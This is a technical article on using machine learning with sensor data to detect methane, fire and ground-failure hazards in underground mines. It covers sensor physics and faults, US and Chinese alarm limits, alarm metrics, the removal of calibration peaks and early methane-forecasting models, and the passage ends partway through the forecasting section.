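# Machine learning on sensor data for hazard detection in underground mines: gas, fire and ground failure

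## Underground hazards and the alarms already in use

Machine learning for hazard detection in underground mines involves fitting statistical models to a mine's sensor records to warn of gas build-up, fire or ground failure. Most of the sensors are already installed. Coal mines in particular have networks of instruments that measure methane, carbon monoxide, temperature, airflow and rock movement, and send the readings to a control room on the surface. These networks usually use threshold alarms, which go off when one sensor's reading crosses a fixed limit. A trained model uses many sensors' current readings and recent history to produce a score or a forecast.

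Underground hazards still kill many people. A blast at a coal mine in North China killed 82 people in May 2026, according to China Daily (2026). Sxcoal's trade-news page *Coal Mine Safety* reports that Shanxi province approved 17 new coal safety rules after a gas explosion there that month.

### Gas, fire and rock

Coal holds methane in its pores and cracks and releases it when miners cut the seam or the surrounding ground breaks. In air, methane explodes at concentrations between about 5 and 15 percent by volume, most violently near 9.5 percent. Below that range there is too little methane for a flame to spread, and above it there is too little oxygen. A mixture above 15 percent is still dangerous because fresh air will dilute it into the explosive range. Methane is lighter than air and can gather in a layer under the roof, so a sensor at head height may read 0.5 percent while a pocket above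 it holds 5 percent. A spark from a motor or the hot streak a cutting pick leaves on sandstone can ignite the gas. The blast may then lift coal dust off the floor and cause it to explode too.

Diaz (2022), in *Development of Univariate and Multivariate Forecasting Models for Methane Gas Emissions*, attributes around 80 percent of accidents and 90 percent of deaths in US underground coal mining over the last hundred years to methane explosions. Those shares almost certainly describe only disasters with many deaths, because roof falls, which tend to kill one or two miners at a time, account for a large part of total deaths.

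Carbon monoxide is both a poison and an early sign of fire. It has no colour or smell, and it binds to haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in blood, more than 200 times as strongly as oxygen does. Around 1,000 parts per million (0.1%) can kill within a few hours, and the gas often kills miners who survive the blast of an explosion. Coal reacts slowly with oxygen even at ordinary temperatures. The reaction gives off heat, and warmer coal gives off more carbon monoxide, so the concentration can rise by a few parts per million well before any smoke appears. Diesel engines and explosives also give off carbon monoxide and cause many nuisance alarms, which are false alarms with a real but harmless cause.

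Slow heating becomes a fire where air leaks through broken coal fast enough to supply oxygen but too slowly to carry the heat away. Fires also commonly start at conveyors, where a seized roller can get hot enough to ignite coal dust or the belt. A fire uses up oxygen, fills the airways downstream with smoke and can ignite methane, and the crew may have only one or two ways out.

At a depth of 1,000 metres, the weight of the overlying ground produces a pressure of roughly 25 megapascals, about 250 times that of the atmosphere. When miners remove coal or ore, the load shifts onto the rock that remains. The roof may sag and fall, or the wall may fail in a rockburst, a sudden and violent ejection of stressed rock or coal into the opening. Much of the cracking that precedes these failures happens inside the rock, out of sight. Sensors can record some of it as microseismic events, which are small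 vibrations from cracking rock, but rock in a working mine cracks all the time, usually without any collapse.

### The longwall face, its air and the goaf

Much of the research on gas concerns longwall mining. A longwall face is a wall of coal, commonly 200 to 400 metres long, and a shearer travels back and forth along it, cutting a slice on each pass. A row of hydraulic supports holds up the roof over the machine and the crew. After each pass the supports move forward, and the roof behind them collapses. The collapsed area, which is mostly inaccessible, is called the goaf.

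Fresh air typically arrives through a tunnel at one end of the face, sweeps across the face and leaves through another tunnel, the return, at the other end. It picks up methane from the fresh cut, the broken coal on the conveyor and the goaf, so concentrations tend to be highest near the return end. When barometric pressure falls, gas also expands out of the goaf into the airways. Diaz tested barometric pressure and coal production as explanatory variables for methane at three working mines in the eastern United States. Many US mines run bleeders, airways that draw gas out of worked-out areas and keep it away from the crew.

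Mines place sensors to match these locations. Methane sensors sit on or near the shearer, at the return end of the face and further along the return. Carbon monoxide sensors are spaced along conveyor tunnels, and temperature sensors sit at the belt drives. Airflow meters and fan monitors track the ventilation. Gauges in the hydraulic supports measure roof load, and vibration sensors in the surrounding rock detect microseismic events. Workers cannot enter the goaf to service instruments, so mines often draw gas samples out of it through long tubes. *煤自燃监测预警技术研究进展及展望* (2025), a Chinese review of monitoring for coal self-heating, treats the goaf and the working face as separate settings with their own techniques.

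An alarm cannot make up for wrong sensor readings, so even small errors in sensor placement matter. A penalty notice from the city of Huainan (淮南市政府, 2026) faulted a mine whose infrared temperature sensor sat about 300 millimetres from the edge of a conveyor's drive drum, when the standard required the middle of the drum. The notice also faulted the mine for not regularly calibrating a machine-mounted methane sensor that was part of a power cut-off.

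### From a sensor to a power cut

When methane rises at the return end of a longwall face, the sensor there turns the concentration into an electrical signal. A nearby control unit compares the signal with its limits and sends the value by cable to the surface, where the control room's software logs it and shows it on a map or trend chart. If the reading crosses the warning limit, a light or siren goes off at the face and an alarm appears on the operator's screen. At a higher limit, a relay opens the circuit breaker, and the shearer and conveyor stop. In a sound design, the underground equipment cuts the power without waiting for the surface. The operator then telephones the section, the crew increases the airflow or leaves, and nobody restores the power until the reading has dropped.

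The monitoring system itself stays on because its circuits are intrinsically safe, which means they carry too little energy to ignite gas. Cutting power removes one source of ignition but not the gas, which people still have to deal with. Engineers use safety integrity levels to specify how reliably such a protective chain must work.

An alarm may depend on a person seeing the warning and being able to act on it. Marks and Riley (1996), two members of the US mine safety review commission, considered a dispute over whether Consolidation Coal had broken the law because the warning light on a longwall's methane monitor was not visible to anyone who could switch the longwall off. Mines also keep manual checks. The West Virginia Code's *Actions to detect and respond to excess methane* requires a qualified person to test for methane with a hand-held device before electrical equipment enters the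 area nearest the face, and to repeat the test at least every twenty minutes while the equipment is there.

### The legal action levels

Federal rules for US coal mines require specific actions at certain methane concentrations. *Actions for excessive methane*, in the continuously updated online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), listed the following levels in June 2026.

| Place | Methane | What the mine must do |
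|---|---|---|
| Working place or intake airway | 1.0% | Switch off equipment, improve ventilation at once, stop other work |
| Working place or intake airway | 1.5% | Withdraw people, disconnect power at its source |
| Return air from a working section | 1.0% | Improve ventilation at once |
| Return air from a working section | 1.5% | Withdraw people, cut power, stop other work |
| Bleeder air, just before it joins another airstream | 2.0% | Keep methane from exceeding this level |

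The 1.0 percent level is one-fifth of the lowest explosive concentration. The margin must allow for higher gas concentrations away from the sensor and for the time people need to respond. During a withdrawal, the law allows a few people to stay, mainly to fix the problem.

The rule also offers an alternative for return air, under which a mine does not have to act at 1.0 percent if it meets three conditions. It must supply at least 27,000 cubic feet of air per minute (about 13 cubic metres per second), or more if its ventilation plan requires it. It must spread rock dust, an inert powder that keeps coal dust from exploding, throughout production. It must also run a continuous monitor that gives a visible and audible signal at 1.5 percent. US law therefore already gives mines some latitude in exchange for continuous sensing, though only a simple threshold alarm is required.

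A separate federal section covers automatic shutdown. As Marks and Riley quote it, a methane monitor on coal-face machinery must give a warning at 1.0 percent and stop the machine at 2.0 percent or when the monitor malfunctions. Between those two levels, the crew is responsible for switching off the machine. The rules for US metal and nonmetal mines, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025), require monitors on longwall systems to cut the power at 1.5 percent and whenever a sensor loses power. According to the same text, in some of those mines everyone except the people correcting the ventilation must withdraw at 1.0 percent.

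US coal mine rules set carbon monoxide limits relative to the normal local level. Where a mine uses an atmospheric monitoring system in a belt tunnel whose air goes on to a working section, the system must give an alert at 5 parts per million above that level and an alarm at 10 above it. Staff search for the cause of an alert, and if there is an alarm, the affected crew goes to a safe place unless staff know that the cause is harmless. These limits are far below poisonous concentrations because they are meant to catch a fire while it is small.

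China's revised *Coal Mine Safety Regulations* took effect on 1 February 2026. 郭 (2025), in *新版《煤矿安全规程》将于明年施行 立规明矩强化矿山安全治理*, counted 56 new articles and 353 substantively changed ones. The previous version, 国家安全生产监督管理总局's *煤矿安全规程* (2016), required methane sensors at longwall faces to sound an alarm at 1.0 percent and cut power at 1.5 percent, and allowed power to be restored only below 1.0 percent. In the return airway, both the alarm and the power cut were set at 1.0 percent. Carbon monoxide was capped at 24 parts per million, measured as an absolute value rather than a rise above a baseline. Most published Chinese studies use data from the years when these limits applied. Because so much of the text has changed, the 2016 limits are not a safe guide to a mine's duties today.

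### Detecting, forecasting and flagging precursors

Papers in this field often claim to provide "early warning" without specifying what the warning is for. The term covers three separate tasks, and a good result in one is weak evidence of good results in the others.

Detection means determining whether there is a fire or an abnormal gas build-up now. A threshold alarm uses one reading, while a model can combine several. Suppose carbon monoxide at one station is up by 4 parts per million, just short of a US alert. If a diesel vehicle has just passed and the airflow is normal, the likely cause is exhaust. If there is no vehicle nearby, and the next station downwind shows the same slow rise along with a warmer belt drive, somebody should go and look. Combining readings could allow an alarm at a lower concentration, or reduce nuisance alarms at the same one.

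Forecasting predicts a future reading, such as the highest methane concentration between three and six minutes from now. A threshold alarm can't do this because it sounds only once the gas has arrived. A forecast lets the crew slow the shearer or increase the airflow before the power trips, which avoids lost production and wear on the electrical gear. Training data are plentiful because each new reading can be used to check a forecast made a few minutes earlier. But the model usually predicts a methane exceedance, a period in which a sensor reads above its warning or alarm limit, and most exceedances end with more air and no explosion. A model that forecasts them well has learned how gas moves in these routine events, which doesn't establish that it could forecast a disaster.

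A precursor is a change in readings that tends to come before a hazardous event. Flagging one means, for example, estimating from a rising rate of microseismic events whether a rockburst will happen in the next shift. No sensor measures rockburst risk directly, so the model must learn how readings relate to it from past bursts, and a mine may have had only a handful. Mines also use fixed limits for this task, such as a daily count of tremors. A model might also take into account where the tremors cluster, how their energy changes and how fast mining is advancing. This is the most ambitious of the tasks and has the fewest real events for training or testing.

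Whether a reading counts as a detection or a precursor depends on the event being studied. A methane reading of 1.2 percent is a detection if the event is an exceedance of the methane limit, and a precursor if the event is an explosion. A reported success rate therefore means little unless the paper specifies the event.

### Measuring an alarm's performance

Suppose a model scores 10,000 ten-minute windows at one longwall face, about ten weeks of operation. A separate methane exceedance follows soon after each of 20 of these windows. The counts in this example are invented.

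| | Exceedance followed | No exceedance |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 15 | 100 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,880 |

Recall is the share of real events that the system caught, here 15 of 20, or 75 percent. The other five are missed events, meaning the alarm came too late or not at all. Precision is the share of alarms that were right, here 15 of 115, or 13 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of normal windows that the model wrongly flagged, here 100 of 9,980, or about 1 percent.

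At this face, a 1 percent false alarm rate means 100 false alarms in ten weeks, more than one a day, and the crew finds nothing wrong after nearly seven out of eight alarms. Most alarms are false because normal windows outnumber dangerous ones by about 500 to 1. Accuracy is an even worse guide than the false alarm rate, because a system that never gave an alarm would be right in 99.8 percent of windows, compared with 98.95 percent for this model.

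All of these figures depend on where the operator sets the model's cut-off score. With a lower cut-off, the model detects more events but gives more false alarms. AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate at every cut-off, does not depend on the cut-off chosen. It equals the probability that the model scores a random dangerous case above a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example contains 199,600 pairs of one dangerous and one safe window, and an AUC of 0.95 would mean that the model ranked 189,620 of them correctly. The operator could not work out from the AUC alone how many alarms to expect per shift.

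The table does not include lead time, the time between a warning and the event it warns of. If the alarm comes at 10:40 and methane crosses the limit at 10:52, the lead time is 12 minutes. That is plenty of time to slow a shearer, but it may be too little for a crew to walk out through several kilometres of tunnel.

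## The sensors and the ways their readings fail

Gas must seep through a sensor's dust cap and then react or absorb light before it registers, which takes half a minute in some instruments. This delay reduces the lead time for a warning. A model has only the sensor's readings, so it learns the sensor's faults along with the behaviour of the mine.

### Catalytic methane sensors

Most methane sensors in coal mines burn a little of the gas and measure the heat. Chilton, in *Use of a Total Flammable Gas Detector in Mine Recovery*, describes the usual element, a pellistor, as a spiral of thin platinum wire coated with porous alumina and a metal catalyst. A current heats the wire. Methane diffuses in through a flame barrier and burns on the catalyst, and the added heat raises the wire's electrical resistance. A bridge circuit compares this pellistor with a second one that does not react to methane.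 Air temperature affects both, so the difference in their resistance depends mainly on the methane.

Each molecule of methane needs two molecules of oxygen to burn, so ordinary air has too little oxygen to burn all the methane once its concentration passes about 9.5 percent. Beyond that point, the reading falls as the methane concentration rises. Kissell's *Sampling for Methane in Mines and Tunnels* gives working limits of less than 8 percent methane and more than 10 percent oxygen. Above 8 percent methane, the reading may rise sharply and then decline or waver. A model given only the later part of that curve could misclassify it as gas clearing from the face.

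Chilton reports measurements from a Pennsylvania coal mine that caught fire in October 1990. The operator sealed the mine, and investigators pumped gas up from it. The gas contained only 2 to 3 percent oxygen. A catalytic meter read 0.9 percent, but laboratory analysis found the equivalent of 6.6 percent methane. An alarm set at 1.0 percent would not have gone off. Less than a month later, the meter read 1.9 percent and the laboratory figure was 4.4 percent. At another shaft two miles away, where oxygen was above 16 percent, the meter read about 3.5 percent and the laboratory figure was 3.3 percent.

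High gas concentrations can also cause lasting damage to the sensor. According to a sensor manual reproduced by the equipment maker Conspec Controls, prolonged exposure can shift the zero reading, and the detector's surface begins to break down at 40 percent gas.

Silicones, which are common in sealants and lubricants, poison the catalyst. Kawahata (1981) tested six vapours in *Poisoning Of Catalytic Methane Sensors* and found that the three siloxanes, a family of silicone compounds, did the most harm. *How is a gas sensor poisoned by volatile methylsiloxanes?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the loss of sensitivity is permanent because siloxanes break down on the sensing material and leave silica and similar compounds behind. *Silicone Vapor Poisoning of Catalytic Methane Sensors* (1978) reports that charcoal and carbon cloth filters lengthen a sensor's life. Hydrogen sulphide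 can also reduce sensitivity, but fresh air restores it.

According to Blackline Safety's *Pellistor (Catalytic Bead) Sensor Technical Notes*, only a test with known gas can identify poisoning. The readings of a sensor that has lost 30 percent of its sensitivity still rise and fall with the shearer, but every value is 30 percent too low. Dust on the sensor head can also lower the reading. Kissell advises flooding the head with calibration gas and treating any reading below 90 percent of the known concentration as a sign of trouble. He reports that methane instruments usually fail by missing gas and rarely give false positives.

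Catalytic sensors need frequent adjustment and replacement. *An Online Calibration Method Based on n-Tuple and Opportunistic Communication* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) lists their life as under two years, compared with five to eight for infrared sensors, and cites Chinese rules from 2001 that required adjustment every seven days.

### Infrared and laser methane sensors

Methane absorbs infrared light at particular wavelengths, including one near 3.3 micrometres. An infrared sensor shines a lamp through a small chamber of mine air, filters out most other wavelengths and measures the intensity, I, of the light that gets through. It then calculates the methane concentration, c, from I = I₀e^(−kcL), where I₀ is the intensity in clean air, L is the length of the light path and k is how strongly methane absorbs the light. Nothing burns, so the sensor works without oxygen and at up to 100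 percent methane, though Kissell notes that water vapour and dust can interfere.

Ethane, which accompanies methane in some coal seams, absorbs infrared light at some of the same wavelengths as methane. In *Use of infrared sensors for monitoring methane in underground mines*, Taylor, Chilton and Martikainen put two infrared instruments and a catalytic one in a box and injected gas containing about 95 percent methane and 4 percent ethane. One infrared instrument read about 1.5 times as high as the other two, probably because its optical filter let through light that ethane absorbs. They cut that instrument's later readings by a third. This correction works when the gas composition is known and steady. In a mine where the share of ethane changes as the face advances, a model's output could reflect the changing error rather than a change in methane.

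Laser sensors scan a very narrow band around a single methane absorption line, which largely avoids the overlap. *Methane Detection and Monitoring*, from NIOSH, the US government's occupational safety research institute, says fibre-optic sensors measure methane concentrations from 0.5 to 100 percent, and that dust, humidity, lack of oxygen and other gases have little effect on them. The equipment box can be up to 20 kilometres from the sensor head. The 0.5 percent minimum is a drawback for forecasting because the sensor would not detect a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 percent.

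A methane instrument's response time depends heavily on its dust cap. NIOSH's *Guidelines for the Control and Monitoring of Methane Gas* compares how long instruments take to reach 90 percent of their final reading. One infrared instrument took 10 seconds, a catalytic instrument took 19, and a second infrared instrument, which had a dense filter in its cap, took 33. Without their caps, both infrared instruments took about 3 seconds. On a model mining machine in a test gallery, all three gave similar average readings, between 0.37 and 0.41 percent, but the slower ones showed flatter peaks.

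A slow sensor can flatten a short burst of gas considerably. If the sensor approaches its final reading exponentially, a burst lasting t seconds brings it to a fraction 1 − 10^(−t/T) of the true value, where T is the 90 percent response time. A ten-second burst of 2.0 percent methane in otherwise clean air would read 1.8 percent on the 10-second instrument, 1.4 on the 19-second one and 1.0 on the 33-second one. Only the fastest would trip a 1.5 percent limit. Averaging flattens the burst further, and over five minutes it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the mean.

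### Carbon monoxide cells

A carbon monoxide sensor works like a fuel cell. Gas diffuses through a barrier to an electrode, where carbon monoxide reacts with water and releases electrons. Oxygen takes up electrons at another electrode, and the current between the two is proportional to the carbon monoxide concentration. Hydrogen also releases electrons in the cell, so the sensor may register it as carbon monoxide. Lead-acid batteries give off hydrogen as they charge, so a sensor near a charging station can give a reading that suggests a fire.

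Rowland, Yuan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Different Carbon Monoxide Sensors for Battery Charging Stations*, tested seven sensors approved for US coal mines. In air with 25 parts per million of carbon monoxide, the sensors took between 30 and 120 seconds to respond and settled at readings from about 20 to 27. The researchers then exposed them to hydrogen without carbon monoxide. At 100 parts per million of hydrogen, four of the seven gave carbon monoxide readings above 10 parts per million, a common alarm level. At 500 parts per million of hydrogen, only one stayed below that level. Three sensors had built-in compensation for hydrogen, but two of them did no better overall than the uncompensated ones. Beside real batteries in a ventilated room, one sensor read 70 parts per million of carbon monoxide after six hours.

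A concentration of 50 parts per million of nitrogen dioxide, which diesel engines emit, pushed two of the seven sensors past the alarm level. In its slides, the safety equipment maker MSA warns that temperatures of 50 to 60°C can shift a cell's baseline by up to 10 parts per million, which alone could set off a US belt-tunnel alarm. MSA adds that a cell's response to hydrogen changes over its life. A model trained to subtract hydrogen interference from a new cell's readings may therefore get it wrong a year later.

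### Temperature, vibration and roof movement

A point temperature sensor is usually a thermistor or a platinum wire whose resistance changes with temperature. It measures the temperature only where it sits. Broken coal conducts heat poorly, so a heating a few metres away may not register for days. A probe that has come loose from a bearing measures the temperature of the passing air instead.

Fibre-optic systems measure temperature along an entire cable. The instrument fires a short laser pulse into a glass fibre, and a little of the light scatters back at wavelengths slightly longer and shorter than the pulse's. The shorter-wavelength light grows much stronger as the glass warms, while the longer-wavelength light changes less, so their ratio gives the temperature. The return time gives the position: light travels about 200 metres per microsecond in glass, so an echo after 10 microseconds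 comes from one kilometre away. If the system averages over one metre of fibre, a hot spot 20 centimetres long and 50 degrees above its surroundings appears as a rise of only about 10 degrees. A crushed or sharply bent section may shift every temperature reading beyond it, and a break in the fibre loses those readings.

Mines commonly record microseismic events with geophones, in which a coil hangs on a spring near a magnet fixed to the case. When the rock shakes, the case moves and the coil lags behind, which generates a voltage proportional to their relative speed. A loose mounting distorts the signal. A strong tremor nearby can exceed the recorder's range, so the system underestimates the energy of the events that matter most. Clock errors shift the calculated locations of events. In rock that carries vibrations at 5,000 metres per second, an error of 10 milliseconds changes the calculated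 distance by 50 metres.

When a geophone fails, the network stops recording some of the smallest tremors, so the daily count drops even if seismic activity hasn't changed. Adding a geophone has the opposite effect. A model that uses these counts should include only tremors strong enough for the network to have recorded them throughout the period studied.

Roof-displacement gauges, or extensometers, use a wire or rod anchored in a borehole, often several metres above the roof. As rock layers separate, the distance between the anchor and the roof surface grows, and the gauge turns this movement into an electrical signal. A slipping anchor makes the gauge read low. If the anchor lies inside the moving rock, the whole block can sink without changing the reading. The reading also stops changing when the gauge reaches the end of its travel, which may be when the roof is moving fastest.

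### Calibration peaks at the Xinyuan mine

Technicians calibrate a methane sensor by exposing it to gas of known concentration, and the monitoring system may log the resulting reading as if it came from the mine air. Mao, Liang and Li (2026), in *Interpretable Graph–Temporal–Spectral Fusion*, found calibration peaks in records from 1 January to 13 May 2022 for a longwall face at the Xinyuan coal mine in Shanxi, China. About every 15 days, calibration briefly pushed methane readings above 1 percent, the alarm level for Chinese longwall faces at the time.

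The researchers located the peaks from the monitoring records, deleted them and filled each gap with a straight line, a method called linear interpolation. Suppose a sensor read 0.40 percent just before a 20-minute calibration and 0.48 percent just after it. Five minutes into the gap, the filled-in value would be 0.40 + (5/20) × 0.08, or 0.42 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

The researchers had good reason to remove the calibration peaks. Their model, GasNet, learned to reproduce normal readings and flagged those it reproduced badly. The training data covered 104 days, enough for about seven calibrations. With those peaks left in, the model could have learned to treat short rises above 1 percent as normal. The peaks could also have raised the alarm cut-off, which the researchers set from the model's errors on the training data. Either effect would make missed events more likely. In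 a model that forecasts methane exceedances, each peak would count as a real exceedance, and the model might partly learn the maintenance schedule.

Interpolating across a calibration also removes any real rise in gas during that time from the record. A live system can't interpolate, because the next valid reading hasn't been taken yet. It needs a signal that calibration has begun, and must then mark the readings as missing or hold the last good value. Testing a model on cleaned records is therefore an easier task than the one it would face underground.

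A gap in sensor data may itself be informative, for instance if a roof fall has cut the cable or high methane has tripped the power. Filling the gap with smooth values would hide that information. One remedy is to give the model an extra input that marks each value as measured or filled in. Mao and colleagues had no large gaps in their data, and averaging over 15-second windows reduced the effect of occasional missing records.

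### Telling a faulty sensor from a real change

*Fault Detection Using the Clustering-kNN Rule for Gas Sensor Arrays* lists four common faults: bias, impact, constant output and a broken circuit. The experiments used sixteen sensors in a laboratory container of methane. A sensor with a constant-output fault gave a signal similar to its response in clean air, so a steady low reading is poor evidence that the air is safe.

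Software can catch crude faults from a single sensor's readings by flagging values outside the instrument's range, jumps faster than the sensor's response time allows, or readings that stay exactly the same for hours while the shearer is cutting. Even these checks must account for the sensor's location, because a working sensor in a fresh-air tunnel may read zero all day.

Bias and gradual loss of sensitivity are easier to find by comparing neighbouring sensors. The comparison has to allow for the time air takes to carry gas from one sensor to the next. *Research on coal mine longwall face gas state analysis* warns that a simple correlation, which ignores this lag, may miss important patterns. If two sensors are 120 metres apart and the air moves at 2 metres per second, a peak at the upstream sensor should reach the downstream one about a minute later, usually lower and broader. Software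 can shift the upstream record by a minute, use it to predict the downstream reading and track the prediction error. If the error grows steadily over several weeks, one of the sensors is probably drifting. Test gas or a third instrument is needed to identify which one.

Airflow can be used to check methane readings, because the amount of methane passing a point equals the airflow multiplied by the concentration. A current of 20 cubic metres per second at 0.5 percent carries 0.1 cubic metres of methane per second. If the airflow halves and the coal keeps releasing gas at the same rate, the methane reading should rise to 1.0 percent. If it stays at 0.5 percent, either gas release has also halved or one of the instruments is wrong. A faulty instrument is more likely if the shearer is still cutting at the same speed.

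A displaced sensor is harder to spot than a dead one because it still gives accurate readings, but for the wrong place. Kissell notes that methane levels change steeply along a mining machine, so moving the sensor head a foot or two can greatly alter the reading. If somebody moves a sensor towards fresh air, its average reading falls, its peaks shrink and their timing changes relative to peaks at neighbouring sensors. A ventilation change can produce the same pattern, but it usually shows up at several gas sensors and at the airflow meters. An abrupt change at only one sensor, particularly just after maintenance, suggests that someone has moved it. The same checks could help expose deliberate tampering like that at the Yangjiazhai mine.

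Wang and colleagues applied neighbour comparison to methane sensors built into miners' cap lamps, using fixed rules and no trained model. When a miner passes a fixed sensor, the system blends the portable and fixed readings with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If the portable reading differs from the blend by more than a set fraction, the system sends the lamp a correction. In a test with 12 lamps, the method flagged three, with offsets of −0.058, −0.068 and −0.144 percentage points of methane.

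The weak point is the reliance on the fixed sensor. Suppose it has been poisoned and reads 0.30 percent, while an accurate lamp reads 0.50 percent. The blended value is 0.38 percent, and the lamp differs from it by 32 percent. With a limit of 20 percent, one of the values Wang and colleagues used, the system would wrongly adjust the lamp's reading downwards. Neighbouring sensors can also disagree because gas levels differ between them. Kissell notes that poorly mixed gas may give a high reading in one spot and a low one a few feet away, and he treats this as a possible sign of inadequate ventilation. Software that discarded the outlying reading could remove evidence of the problem.

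### Learned calibration and drift correction

In learned calibration, researchers place a cheap or unstable sensor beside a trusted reference instrument and train a model to predict the reference value from the sensor's output, often with temperature and humidity as further inputs. Amoah, Zaid and colleagues (2025), in *Smart sensors, smart calibration*, tested this on three types of low-cost coal-dust sensor, not on gas sensors, in a wind tunnel for about six hours a day over eight days. A neural network performed best, improving on simple linear calibration by 2 to 11 percent across the three types. With the best sensor type, which cost about $30 a unit, the network's corrected readings had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 with the reference instruments.

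That gain is modest, and the test conditions were easy. Humidity in the tunnel stayed between 23 and 43 percent, but many mines are far damper, and according to the paper, particles swell in humid air and distort readings, especially above 75 percent. Eight days is also too short to test correction of drift over months. Correlation doesn't reveal constant errors, so a sensor that always reads 0.3 percentage points too low can still correlate perfectly with the true values.

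A correction learned on one sensor may not suit another of the same design. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Ready for E-Nose Data?* (Choi and Kamruzzaman, 2026) uses laboratory recordings from five supposedly identical units exposed to four gases, including methane and carbon monoxide. The units contain metal-oxide gas sensors, a different type from those described above. The researchers trained models on some units and tested them on one held back from training. A simple neural network identified the gas correctly in about 90 percent of cases on two units, but in 52 percent on a third and 26 percent on a fourth, which is about what guessing would achieve.

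Combining that network with Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model further trained on the gas data, raised average accuracy from 70 to 88 percent and cut the typical error in concentration from 71 to 49 parts per million. The methane in these recordings never exceeded 250 parts per million, one-fortieth of the 1.0 percent alarm level, so the results are little evidence of accuracy near a mine's limits. They are still a good reason to test any learned correction on sensors not used in its training, since mines replace sensors regularly.

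Drift is a more basic problem. According to the review *Autonomous Hazardous Gas Detection Systems*, ageing, poisoning and changes in temperature and humidity can make a trained gas-recognition model obsolete within months. A sensor slowly losing sensitivity can produce the same readings as a coal seam slowly releasing less gas. No model can tell the two apart from those readings alone, so even a learned correction needs occasional checks with test gas or an independent instrument.

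### From a faulty reading to a wrong alarm

A single fault can cause a missed event and then a false alarm. A catalytic sensor that has lost 30 percent of its sensitivity reads 0.98 percent when the true methane concentration is 1.4 percent. That is just under a 1.0 percent limit, so the threshold alarm stays silent. A model trained during the decline may have learned that this location has fairly little gas. If a technician then recalibrates the sensor while the air holds 0.7 percent methane, the reading jumps from 0.49 to 0.70 percent within minutes, and a model that detects rapid rises may sound an alarm although the air hasn't changed.

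US rules require a machine to stop when its methane monitor malfunctions. This protects against a monitor that has stopped working, but not necessarily against one with a poisoned sensor, which can still send plausible readings. Software that detects signs of such a fault can request a test with known gas while leaving the threshold alarm active. If it suppresses the reading instead and the sensor is actually working, the alarm will miss a real rise in methane.

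Sensor faults, or the suspicion of them, can also corrupt training data. Kissell describes a tunnel-boring machine that cuts into gassy ground, and its methane monitor shuts it down. Less gas comes out once the cutting stops, so a worker who arrives later with a hand-held detector finds little, and everyone concludes that the monitor is faulty. If the log lists the shutdown as a false alarm, a model trained on that log will learn to treat a real gas release as harmless.

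## Forecasting methane minutes ahead

A methane forecast uses recent readings from many of a mine's sensors to estimate what one methane sensor will read a few minutes later, so the crew can act before the power trips.

### Inputs, outputs and horizon

Suppose a longwall has 28 sensors, and let x_t stand for the list of their 28 readings at time t. The model receives the last n of these lists, called the window, and estimates y, the methane concentration at a chosen sensor, τ time steps later. The gap τ is the forecast horizon. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Feature Selection Methods for Predicting Gas Concentration*, write the task as

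ŷ_(t+τ) = f(x_t, x_(t−1), …, x_(t−n+1); θ)

where ŷ is the forecast, f is the model and θ stands for its adjustable parameters. With one reading every 15 seconds, a ten-minute window has n = 40 and contains 1,120 numbers, and a five-minute horizon has τ = 20. Training adjusts θ until the forecasts fit past readings as closely as possible, usually by making the average squared error small.

A model trained to minimize squared error can fail to warn of an unlikely but dangerous rise in methane. Suppose that, under certain conditions, methane reaches 1.4 percent one time in ten and otherwise stays at 0.4 percent. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 0.5 percent, a value that never occurs. Because 0.5 percent is well below any limit, even a correctly fitted model gives the operator no reason to act.

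A different output avoids this. The model can estimate the probability that methane will reach a limit L at any time between a and b steps from now:

p_t = P(max(y_(t+a), …, y_(t+b)) ≥ L)

In the same situation, the answer would be 10 percent, and the mine could decide in advance whether that is high enough to slow the shearer.

### What airflow, pressure and cutting add

The most reused records in this field come from a Polish coal mine. *Methane* (Sikora and Wrobel, 2020) lists what the mine's sensors recorded every second from 2 March to 16 June 2014, about 9.2 million rows. The sensors include seven methane meters in the airways, three airflow meters, and instruments for temperature, humidity and barometric pressure at two places. The records also cover the gas in the methane drainage pipeline and the shearer's speed, direction and motor currents.

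Airflow dilutes methane. If gas release stays the same, a drop in airflow from 20 to 16 cubic metres per second raises the concentration from 0.8 to 1.0 percent. With half the gas release, the same drop would raise it only from 0.4 to 0.5 percent. A model that adds a fixed effect for airflow to one for gas release can't represent this, because the effect of each depends on the level of the other.

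Barometric pressure affects methane levels more slowly. A fall of 11 hectopascals, about 1 percent of the average pressure at the Polish face, lets the gas in the goaf expand by about 1 percent. If the goaf held 500,000 cubic metres of gas, half of it methane (both figures are invented), and the fall took ten hours, the escaping gas would raise the methane concentration in an airflow of 20 cubic metres per second by about 0.35 percentage points. Yet the pressure would change by less than 0.2 hectopascals within any ten-minute window. To learn this effect, a model needs a window of several hours or an input that summarises the longer trend.

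The shearer's motor currents indicate how hard it is cutting, and harder cutting releases more methane, which the air carries to the return end. One of the Polish airflow meters averaged about 1.7 metres per second, and at that speed gas would take roughly two and a half minutes to cross a 250-metre face. A model can use this delay because the shearer's current rises before the methane does. At horizons beyond the travel time, the forecast depends partly on coal that nobody has cut yet. The model has to assume that cutting will continue as usual, and it will be wrong whenever the driver stops unexpectedly.

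### From autoregression to LSTMs

The oldest approach, the autoregressive model, forecasts a sensor's next reading as a weighted sum of its recent readings plus a constant. Suppose a sensor averages 0.4 percent methane, and 90 percent of any departure from that average remains after each minute. If it now reads 0.9 percent, the five-minute forecast is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.70 percent. The model in this example always forecasts a return towards the average, so it can never predict that a reading will rise past an alarm threshold set above that average.

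ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) extends the idea by correcting for its own recent errors. It can also model the changes between readings instead of the readings themselves, which lets it follow a trend. The basic form does not use data on the shearer or the fan, but other versions accept extra inputs, and Diaz used barometric pressure and coal production. *Gas concentration prediction based on SSA algorithm with CNN-BiLSTM-attention* (2025) describes ARIMA and multiple linear regression as effective with limited data but dependent on manual recalibration.

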